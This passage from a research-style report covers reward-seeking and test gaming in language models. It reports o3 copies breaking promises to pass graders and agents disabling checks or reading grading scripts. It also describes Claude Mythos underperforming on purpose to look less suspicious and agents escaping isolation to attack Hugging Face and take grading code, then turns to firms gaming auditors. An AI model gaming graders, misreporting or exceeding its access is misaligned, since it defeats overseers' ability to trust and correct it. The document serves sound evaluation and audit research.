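| A model solves the task without considering how anyone will grade it | No | No | No |

The second row is the hardest to notice because the model does good work, but it does so only as long as it expects a grader to catch the trick.

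The definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining. The two behave alike while a grader is present. A model can also be a reward-seeker only in some settings. For example, it might think about graders when it writes code, which resembles its training, but not in ordinary conversation.

### Why reading the model's reasoning is not enough

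When the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and a model that follows the developer's intentions give the same answers. Their written reasoning can reveal the difference, but not reliably. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came with no written reasoning about the grader.

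Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Most of the changes Anthropic saw were in style and presentation, so awareness of a grader does not by itself mean serious misconduct.

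A tester could also state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but capable models tend to recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users against the grader's stated preference because it thought the real graders would reward it for doing so. Its apparent loyalty to users was therefore also reward-seeking.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

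Højmark and colleagues avoided the prompt by changing what the model believed beforehand. They trained it further on invented articles, memos and textbooks that presented a false claim as fact, much as Marks and colleagues did in the auditing experiment. The method has four steps:

1. Pick a choice with no right answer. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension.
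2. Write two sets of documents. In one, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

Here R is the share of outputs that have the feature *f* (comprehensions, in this example). G_f means the copy believes the grader prefers *f*, and D_¬f means it believes the opposing party prefers the alternative. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the model sides with the other party.

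The experiment includes an opposing party to rule out an innocent explanation. A model that learns only that graders like comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them to please users. In early trials, for example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using comprehensions.

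The full experiment used three style choices and four sources for the preference: the grader, users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that should have little influence. Each copy read roughly 9,200 documents. None was meant to show an AI model following the preference, because the copy could then have imitated the example regardless of the grader.

Raw gaps are hard to compare when a behavior starts out very rare or very common. A rise from 1% to 10% and a rise from 50% to 59% are both 9 points, but the first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by about 1.4. Højmark and colleagues therefore mostly report the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate R with ln(R / (1 − R)) before subtracting.

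### Checking the method on models with known aims

To test whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party each version was trained to please every time. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the opposing party was the user.

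On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, since gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version's user-pleasing habits were the weakest of the three. That is plausible, and this version's gaps did move towards the user compared with the original model's. But it means that changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size.

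A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and they had learned to pass by editing the test files. This table shows the average grader gap for the choice between comprehensions and loops in short Python tasks.

| Model | Original version | After learning to reward hack |
|---|---|---|
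| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

This fits Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b was more inclined to reward hack. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the two models seem to have learned something broader than that one trick. The pattern appeared on most of the other tasks, although Kimi K2.5's gaps were smaller or negative on one set, where one of the three style choices rarely varied.

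The 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b are harder to interpret. The model may already have been partly a reward-seeker, or the documents about graders may have been more convincing than those about other parties. A difference in how convincing the documents were cannot explain the rise to 86, because both versions received the same documents.

### Four stages of o3's training

The main experiment used four versions of o3 that OpenAI saved at different points in one training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers needed 36 copies of each version, or 144 in all, to cover three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions for each pair. They gave the copies 14 sets of coding tasks.

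Averaged over these tasks, the grader gap against each of users, leadership and EU law grew between the earliest and the latest version. The gaps among those three changed much less. The grader gap grew most clearly on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, described below. It grew less, and sometimes not at all, on coding exercises in a realistic working environment and on tasks that mixed code with a moral dilemma.

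Later versions might have absorbed the documents better, or remembered more of them because they reasoned for longer. The flat gaps between the other parties do not rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and EU law would show no gap however well it remembered both. Better memory could still magnify an existing preference for the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested these and other explanations separately and found that none accounted for the rise.

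### Honesty that depends on the grader

An unwanted comprehension in code is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with documents about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then took a coding test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but cannot finish the task without it.

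| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission that the task was impossible, decided that the unit tests would fail, made the promise and broke it. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

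The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any of the documents, so they did not make an honest model dishonest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%, even though the documents that taught this belief also described the leadership as preferring a finished task. A tester who saw only the copy that had read those documents would have recorded a fairly honest model and had no reason to expect the 87% result.

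In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of who the documents said wanted honesty. The documents also described situations much like the promise test, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how honest the model would be in unfamiliar settings.

### How far the result reaches

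All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The versions tested had no safety training, unlike the models companies release. The comparison also covers only the parties the researchers chose, so some other influence, such as OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave, might outweigh the grader.

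*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. It did not find the grader effect. Perhaps Olmo's training gave it less reason to think about graders. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that training on the documents did not instill the intended beliefs. The result weakens the assumption that all such training produces reward-seekers, but it casts little doubt on the o3 measurements.

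The method relies on the model believing false documents, so it may also stop working with more capable models, which might notice that someone planted the belief.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers usually respond to a narrow trick by training on more varied tasks, so that the trick stops earning reward, but this may encourage reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across all the tasks, such as seeking reward.

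More varied training favors the general habit of asking what the grader checks over tricks that each work on only one kind of task. Suppose training rewards a model 1,000 times, split evenly across 10 kinds of task, each with its own trick. Each trick can help earn at most 100 rewards, but the general habit can help earn all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the limit for each trick falls to 10, while the limit for the habit is still 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start.

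Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy. If every grader were accurate, it would score as well as reward-seeking, and training would not favour either. Suppose instead that 3 graders in 100 are flawed. A capable reward-seeker can score well on all 100 tasks, while a model that does what the user wants scores well on only 97. Variety among the tasks does not create this advantage by itself, but it prevents a model from gaining the advantage by memorising a few tricks.

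Developers can shrink the advantage by repairing the flawed graders. They can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it may exploit a flaw, so that doing so no longer goes against their wishes. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an Anthropic study in which reward hacking in coding tasks led to much broader misconduct, including sabotage. Preventing the hacking, inoculation prompting and adding varied safety training all helped. The post itself favours a milder interpretation, in which a model can learn to reward hack without becoming badly misaligned in other ways.

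Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training may favour. It says it is far from certain that any of them will emerge, partly because inoculation prompting can make good motives score nearly as well. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that models with such motives are more likely to emerge than schemers, which pursue hidden long-term aims, and are at first easier to defend against. They are easier to defend against partly because separate copies usually have no common goal, since each reward-seeker seeks only the reward for its own actions.

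### Tampering with the scoring process

Some systems interfere with the grader as well as guessing what it rewards. The transcripts in which Hamin and Edelman found cheating show how this interference differs from other ways of getting an unearned pass.

| Test | What some agents did | Share of transcripts, at least | Did it change the scoring process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found the answers online | 0.3% | No |
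| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the code passed its tests | 0.2% | Yes |
| CVE-Bench (attacking a known weakness) | Crashed the server without using the weakness | 4.8% | No, the scoring was too loose |

Hamin and Edelman group the last two rows as "grader gaming", but they need different fixes. Keeping the agent away from the checks would stop it from disabling them, but preventing the crashes would require a better definition of success.

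Agents may also study a grader without changing it. Højmark and colleagues report that early and late versions of o3 searched for or read their grading scripts in up to a third of runs on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. They also cite a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. METR recorded a higher rate of cheating for this model than for any other public model it had tested in the same way.

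A much larger incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI said that five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

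METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Reward-seekers would be expected to want this, because knowing the scoring helps with many tasks and an answer helps with only one. But this doesn't prove the agents were reward-seekers, because a conscientious agent might also want to know how its work will be scored, though it would be less likely to break rules to find out. The clearest sign of reward-seeking is what an agent does when the scoring and the request conflict, which the grader gap is designed to measure.

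The incident also makes it less reassuring that reward-seekers have no common goal. Hundreds of agents that each want their own reward can still cooperate if the same information would help them all.

### What a low cheating rate proves

A measured cheating rate depends on both how often a model cheats and how often the tester catches it. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks and the tester catches 80% of those cases, so the measured rate is 8%. If its successor cheats on 20% of tasks but hides it better, and the tester catches only 20% of cases, the measured rate falls to 4% even though the new model cheats twice as often.

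*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the run by the model's written reasoning would have overestimated how well the penalty worked. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes while it reasons.

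A model can also mislead a tester by lowering its own score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A tester who looked only for implausibly good results would have missed the cheating.

Tasks with no legitimate solution avoid part of this problem, because a model can pass them only by cheating or through a fault in the test. NIST, the US standards agency that hosts CAISI, describes work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common tests. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more. These rates are far higher than those in Hamin and Edelman's table, but they measure what models do when honest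 work cannot succeed, and most ordinary tasks can be done honestly.

Even perfect detection does not help if models behave differently in tests. An OpenAI post on how models reason about oversight reports that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Regulators had a similar problem with cars that detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. A reward-seeking model can change its behavior in this way without a separate plan to deceive, because it will be honest in tests if it believes that testers reward honesty.

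A developer can check for this by running the same tasks with and without a notice that the model is being tested. Less cheating with the notice is a warning sign, but the model may simply have learned from the notice which rules apply. A third set of runs, with the rules stated but no mention of a test, would help separate the two explanations. If cheating falls as much with the rules alone, the model probably needed clearer instructions. If it falls only when the prompt mentions a test, the model is more likely to be responding to the tester.

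Small samples also make measured cheating rates uncertain. A model that cheats on 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without cheating once. A rate that looks negligible in a test can also matter in use, since a model that cheats on 0.1% of a million tasks cheats 1,000 times.

There is still a reasonable case that some models are improving. Concealment alone probably doesn't explain the wide spread of CheatBench scores described in the first section, because many kinds of cheating, such as opening a forbidden file, leave a record regardless of what the model writes about them. Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although it did occasionally try to game its grading during training. And a reward-seeker that avoids cheating because graders would catch it is still useful, since it does honest work wherever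 graders are good.

Training against cheating may teach a model which cheating gets caught. Højmark and colleagues cite some early support from an experiment that trained models not to scheme. The training carried over to new situations much less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Companies' own checks have also missed serious problems. Anthropic wrote in its assessment of a series of cybersecurity incidents that its auditing before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a misconfigured security puzzle with no permitted solution. It expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

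Both readings predict less cheating on familiar tests, so more results of that kind cannot decide between them. They differ about unfamiliar tasks, situations where a model has reason to think nobody is checking, and the grader gap. If a model has become more honest, its beliefs about its grader should matter less, and the gap on honesty tests should shrink along with the cheating rate. If the cheating rate falls but the gap stays wide, the model has probably learned what the tests reward.

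## Firms that shape what an auditor sees

A company can pass an audit by meeting the required standard or by controlling what the auditor sees.

### How an audit differs from training

A firm can plan each submission, but it makes far fewer of them than a model in training. A very large online platform in the EU, for example, publishes its content-moderation figures only every six months. However, if its staff use a language model to write the reports, they can generate fifty drafts and submit the one that another model rates most convincing, which restores some of the trial and error of training.

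A model that gets caught loses some reward, whereas a firm can face fines, recalls or prosecution. Misreporting pays only when G > p × F, where G is the firm's gain, p is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty. With a gain of $1 million and a penalty of $20 million, it pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 5%. A large penalty therefore does little to deter a firm that can make getting caught very unlikely.

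A firm can often shape what an auditor sees because it supplies the evidence. It may decide which figures to report, how to define them and which cases to include, whereas training software selects which of a model's outputs to grade. In many markets the firm also chooses and pays its auditor.

### A simulated firm and its auditor

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that tries to get misleading figures past an auditor, such as the share of illegal posts that a platform removes within a day. The simulation has 12 rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports. In each round the true rate drifts slightly at random, and the firm reports a rate and the number of cases behind it. The auditor checks only some rounds. Both sides fix their plans before the first round, but the auditor goes first,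 so the firm can plan around whatever the auditor has announced.

When the auditor checks a round, it learns the true rate m and compares it with the reported rate r. It flags the report if

|r − m| > ε + 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

Here n is the number of cases behind the report, and ε is any extra error the regulator tolerates. The square-root term allows for chance, since an honest firm estimating a rate from a small sample will often be several points off. The factor 1.96 makes the allowance wide enough to cover about 95% of such errors.

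Suppose the firm reports a rate of 0.50, the true rate is 0.45, and ε is zero. With 1,000 cases, the threshold is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or 0.031, so the auditor flags the misstatement of 0.05. With 100 cases, the threshold is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or 0.098, and the same misstatement passes. It passes whenever the auditor sees fewer than about 384 cases, so a firm with 1,000 cases can get the false figure accepted by leaving most of them out.

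Burnat and Davidson gave the firm five ways to misreport.

| Strategy | What the firm reports |
|---|---|
| Delay | The true rate from two rounds earlier |
| Drift | The true rate plus 5 points, in every round |
| Cherry-pick | The highest of five estimates, as if it could choose among several defensible definitions |
| Attrition | The true rate plus 5 points, using 100 cases instead of 1,000, whenever the true rate is below 40% |
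| OffAuditDrift | The truth in rounds when it expects an audit, and 5 points more in the others |

They tested these against five audit policies. The next table shows the average number of rounds before the auditor flagged a report. For Attrition, the true rate started at 30%, so the firm cut its sample in every round.

| Audit policy | Drift | Attrition | OffAuditDrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, in the sixth round | 5 | Never | Never |
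| Every third round | 2 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum of 500 cases | 2 | 2 | Never |
| Fifth and ninth rounds, then every round once a gap exceeds 4 points | 4 | Never | Never |

Cherry-picking inflated the reported rate by about 4.5 points on average, almost as much as Drift, and an auditor who checked every third round took 2.7 rounds to flag it. Delay barely changed the average because the true rate was as likely to rise as to fall. Delay would help a firm more if its performance were getting steadily worse.

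### Unaudited rounds

If the auditor skips even one round and the firm knows which, the firm can tell the truth when audited and misreport the rest of the time. Under audits every third round, the firm misreports in the other eight rounds, and Burnat and Davidson measure the result as 8 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 400 misstated cases. Auditing more often after a suspicious gap doesn't help, because the audited rounds never show a gap.

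The auditor can check every round or keep the audit dates secret. When Burnat and Davidson hid the dates of the four random audits, a firm that misreported in every round lasted 1.3 rounds on average before being caught. A firm that told the truth only in the rounds it guessed would be audited lasted 2.1. The auditor caught both firms in all 30 runs.

However, both firms misreported in at least eight of the 12 rounds, and secret audits work less well against a firm that rarely misreports. Four secret audits have a 97% chance of catching a firm that misreports in six rounds, but only a one-in-three chance of catching one that misreports once. To deter a single misreport, the penalty would have to be more than three times the gain.

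### Thin evidence

Checking every round still fails if the firm can choose how much evidence to provide. With 100 cases behind each report, a 5-point misstatement always falls within the margin allowed for chance. In the simulation, the auditor who checked more often after a suspicious gap audited eight rounds of the Attrition strategy and formally flagged none of them.

A minimum sample size solves this. With a minimum of 500 cases, the auditor flagged Attrition at the first audit. A firm that met the minimum would face a threshold of about 0.044 at a reported rate of 0.5, too small to hide a 5-point misstatement. But the minimum also penalises an honest firm that has only 300 cases. Burnat and Davidson suggest tracking the number of cases over time, since a sudden fall from 1,000 to 100 is more suspicious than a steady 300.

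Shrinking the sample also changes whose cases are misstated. With audits every third round, Drift produced 400 misstated cases among the people its reports covered. Attrition produced 39 among the people covered and 534 among those left out. A regulator who looked only at the people in the report would think the problem had almost disappeared.

An auditor needs both a minimum sample and secret audit dates, because a minimum sample does not stop a firm from misreporting only between audits, and secret dates would not make a report with 100 cases fail the test. The auditor must also allow for false alarms. In a separate test with honest firms whose figures contained ordinary sampling error, four audits produced at least one false alarm in 16.5% to 19.5% of runs. A stricter standard of proof cut this to 4% to 6.5%, but the auditor who checked every third round then took 4.2 rounds to catch cherry-picking.

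All these data are synthetic. Burnat and Davidson chose the 5-point misstatement and the tenfold cut in sample size because those values trigger the two failures. Their simulated firm faces no penalties and doesn't adapt its plan, and their auditor always learns the exact truth. Most of the results follow directly from the formula. The results are good evidence that audit rules of this kind have these weaknesses, but Burnat and Davidson did not estimate how often real firms misreport, so the results don't show how many firms exploit them.

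### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen installed software in some of its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA formally accused the company in September 2015 over cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

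The test readings were accurate, so a more honest tester or more of the same tests would not have exposed the problem. Secret test dates would not have helped either, because the software detected the test while it was happening. A remedy had to include tests that the software could not distinguish from ordinary driving. Researchers at West Virginia University had measured high emissions by driving the cars on public roads with portable equipment. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis.

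A week after its accusation, the EPA wrote to carmakers that it was adding tests to look for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). The warning itself could deter cheating if carmakers could not predict what the new tests would involve.

The case shows that a large company will sometimes build a system to defeat its evaluator despite the risk of heavy penalties. One case cannot show how common this is, and the cases regulators uncover may differ from those they miss.

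### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

In Gujarat, a state in western India, the auditors themselves reported false readings. The state required certain industrial plants to submit environmental audits, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they made four changes:

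- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- A second team measured some of the same pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% did. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant.

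The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, presumably because a false pass had become harder to get. An audit reform can therefore change what firms do as well as what auditors write about them.

This is much stronger evidence than the simulation or the Volkswagen case, since it compares real firms assigned at random. But the reform made several changes at once, so the overall result does not separate the effect of changing who picked and paid the auditor from the effect of the repeat measurements. An auditor who knows that someone may check the readings has a reason to be honest even when the client pays.

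The false readings also left a pattern that other regulators can look for. If many results fall just under a limit and few fall just above it, someone may be adjusting them. Plants that do only what the law requires would produce some of the same pattern, so it is a reason to measure again but doesn't prove fraud.

### When disclosure helps

Audits and transparency laws assume that a regulator can judge a system once it has the right information. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that this assumption holds when a company is keeping a secret, but not when the system adapts to its evaluation. Rost distinguishes six reasons overseers cannot see what they need to.

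| Kind of opacity | What gets in the way | Rost's example | Does disclosure solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner keeps the system secret | COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend | Yes |
| Complexity | There is too much to review | Over 1,250 AI medical devices authorised in the US | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn words such as "fairness" into technical rules | The EU AI Act | Partly |
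| Epistemic | There is nothing physical to measure | Nuclear inspections as a model for AI | No |
| Adversarial | The system detects tests and behaves differently in them | Advanced models tested by the UK AI Security Institute | No |
| Self-referential | The company sets, runs and interprets its own checks | AI companies' voluntary commitments | No |

COMPAS is simple enough for a statistician to assess, so a court could solve most of the problem by ordering its owner to reveal how it works. But Rost argues that if a model recognises tests, even an evaluator who has the model's weights and training logs may be unable to predict how it will behave once deployed.

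Rost's distinction depends on whether the system responds to oversight, but it leaves out who discloses what to whom. If the auditor tells the firm when and how it will test, an adaptive firm can exploit that, as OffAuditDrift did. If the firm reveals its system to the auditor, the auditor may learn how the system adapts. Volkswagen's code would have incriminated the company if a regulator had read it. A language model's weights are much harder to read, but in the auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues, only the teams with access to the training data found the model's hidden aim. Access can therefore help an auditor find a system's hidden aims, but it doesn't guarantee success.

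The fourth row is also awkward, because Rost groups epistemic opacity with the kinds that changes to information or institutions can reduce, yet says that no reform can make an AI system's abilities countable in the way that nuclear inspectors count centrifuges. This matters for any attempt to copy Gujarat, where the second team could measure smoke. Auditors of an AI company can repeat a test of what a model can do, but if the model fails, that doesn't prove it lacks the ability.

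Rost rated six regulatory arrangements on six qualities, such as accountability, and counted how many were under strain or failing. Nuclear inspection served only as an analogy. The other five arrangements scored as follows:

| Arrangement | Qualities under strain or failing, out of six |
|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in US courts | 3 |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
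| UK AI Security Institute | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The order runs from the least to the most capable AI relative to its overseers, but this is weak evidence that greater capability makes AI harder to govern. One analyst, who also devised the framework, made every rating. The voluntary commitments combine the most capable AI with the weakest institutions, so either could explain their result, and Rost acknowledges that the pattern rests heavily on that one case. The six kinds of opacity are still useful for working out why an audit might fail.

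### Audit duties for AI companies

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but many of its duties were set to start later. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, a provider must keep technical documentation and show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs.

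Most providers carry out this assessment themselves. As Rost notes, the Act requires an outside assessor, or notified body, only for biometric identification. AI in products such as medical devices may also need an outside assessment under the existing rules for those products. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) overstates the role of notified bodies by describing them as responsible for evaluating high-risk systems in areas from policing to hiring. The technical standards that providers need are late, and lawmakers have moved the backstop deadlines to late 2027.

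A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits every year. The audits cover, among other things, how a platform handles the risks of its recommendation algorithms. The platform hires and pays the auditor, although the law bars fees that depend on the result.

In the US, six companies promised outside audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the accord asks for four layers of control:

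1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies later agreed on dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each has until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

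These commitments are all voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". A company that hired an auditor on 31 December and gave it little to examine would still have met that deadline.

### Who picks, pays and informs the auditor

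| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who controls the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant | The auditor takes readings at the plant |
| Gujarat after the reform | Chance | A central fund | The auditor takes readings, and a second team repeats some |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | Nobody, since the provider assesses itself | The provider | The provider |
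| EU AI Act, outside assessment | Usually the provider, from an approved list | The provider | Mostly the provider, though the assessor can run tests |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | Mostly the platform |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Mostly the company |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government runs it | The government | The company, which can refuse access before release |

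The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, but it depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models. Companies can refuse that access, which gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with them. Public funding therefore removes only part of the conflict of interest.

The White House accord largely lets companies decide the auditor's role. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to examine only a few controls, or could have helped design them, and still issue a favourable report. The gap is real, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and could gain business from stricter rules.

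Competition could widen the gap. An auditor who runs fewer tests can charge less, and the client can still announce that it has passed an independent audit. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut this way.

An audit can still be useful when the client pays for it. Companies pay the auditors of their financial accounts, but those auditors need licences, follow common standards and can be sued or lose their right to practise. The accord has no equivalent safeguards, so an AI auditor's main reason to report bad news is its reputation, which offers little protection if outsiders never see the report.

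AI companies update their models often, so an audit can be out of date within weeks, and a model released between audits is equivalent to an unaudited round. Desai describes a new US certification for AI agents that includes quarterly tests. These shorten the gaps between audits, but companies can still prepare for the tests if they know the dates and contents.

The companies could follow Gujarat's example by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors at random and has a second auditor repeat some of the tests. The auditors could choose when to audit and set the minimum number of logs a company must hand over. Random assignment may be the hardest part to copy, because few firms can test the most advanced models and some of those firms already work for the companies they would audit.

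## Documents too long or too tangled to check

Even an independent auditor with full access to a company's files can miss a flaw if the audit burden, the work needed to check the files, is too high. A submission can be hard to audit even when every sentence in it is true.

The burden has several sources, and each needs a different remedy.

| Source | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | A 2,000-page file, when the reviewer has time for 100 pages | Page limits, more reviewers |
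| Technical language | A list of hazards that only fuel-system engineers can follow | Plain wording, expert reviewers |
| Scattered facts | A pipe's temperature on one page and the fuel line beside it on another | Cross-references, one description of the whole system |
| Missing summary | No count of the risks that remain unresolved | A short opening section that says where the evidence is |
| Constant revision | A new version every two weeks, with no list of changes | Dated versions with the changes marked |

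Frequent revisions can keep a reviewer from finishing a document they would otherwise have time to check. Someone who reads 100 pages a day needs 20 working days to read 2,000 pages. If a new version arrives every two weeks with no record of what changed, the reviewer has to start over each time before finishing.

### Reading a sample of a long file

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 pages of a 2,000-page file, chosen at random. If a flaw is visible on a single page, the reviewer has a 5% chance of reading that page. Now suppose the flaw shows only to someone who has read three particular pages, such as one that gives a pipe's temperature, one that shows where the fuel line runs, and one that records past leaks. The chance of reading all three is

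100/2,000 × 99/1,999 × 98/1,998

or about once in 8,000 tries. Reading more pages helps, but the scattered flaw stays hard to find until the reviewer has read most of the file.

| Pages read, out of 2,000 | Chance of reading the one page | Chance of reading all three pages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 200 | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 12% |
| 1,600 | 80% | 51% |

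Hiring more reviewers helps less when a flaw is spread across several pages. If 20 people split a 2,000-page file at random, 100 pages each, someone will read the page containing a simple flaw. But if a flaw is visible only when three pages are read together, the chance that one person gets all three is only about 1 in 400. Unless the reviewers compare notes, the team can read the whole file without anyone seeing that flaw.

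An index changes the odds much more. If it narrows the search to 150 pages that include all three, a reviewer who reads 100 of those has a 29% chance of reading all three, and one who reads all 150 is certain to. A text search can do the same if the pages use the same words. If a part is "the isolation valve" on one page, "V-12" on another and "the fuel shut-off" on a third, a search for any one name misses the other two pages.

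A reviewer can also read a page without seeing why it matters. A reviewer who recognises the importance of each page 80% of the time will put all three together only 51% of the time. An expert who recognises it 95% of the time will put them together 86% of the time. Experts also know which facts should be in the file, so they can notice when one is missing, which searching the file can't reveal.

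Real reviewers usually have better odds than these because they start with whatever looks most dangerous instead of reading at random. But they can do worse than chance if a summary directs them to the wrong pages. Some flaws are also hard to find for mathematical reasons, however well someone organises the file.

### How excess information can capture a regulator

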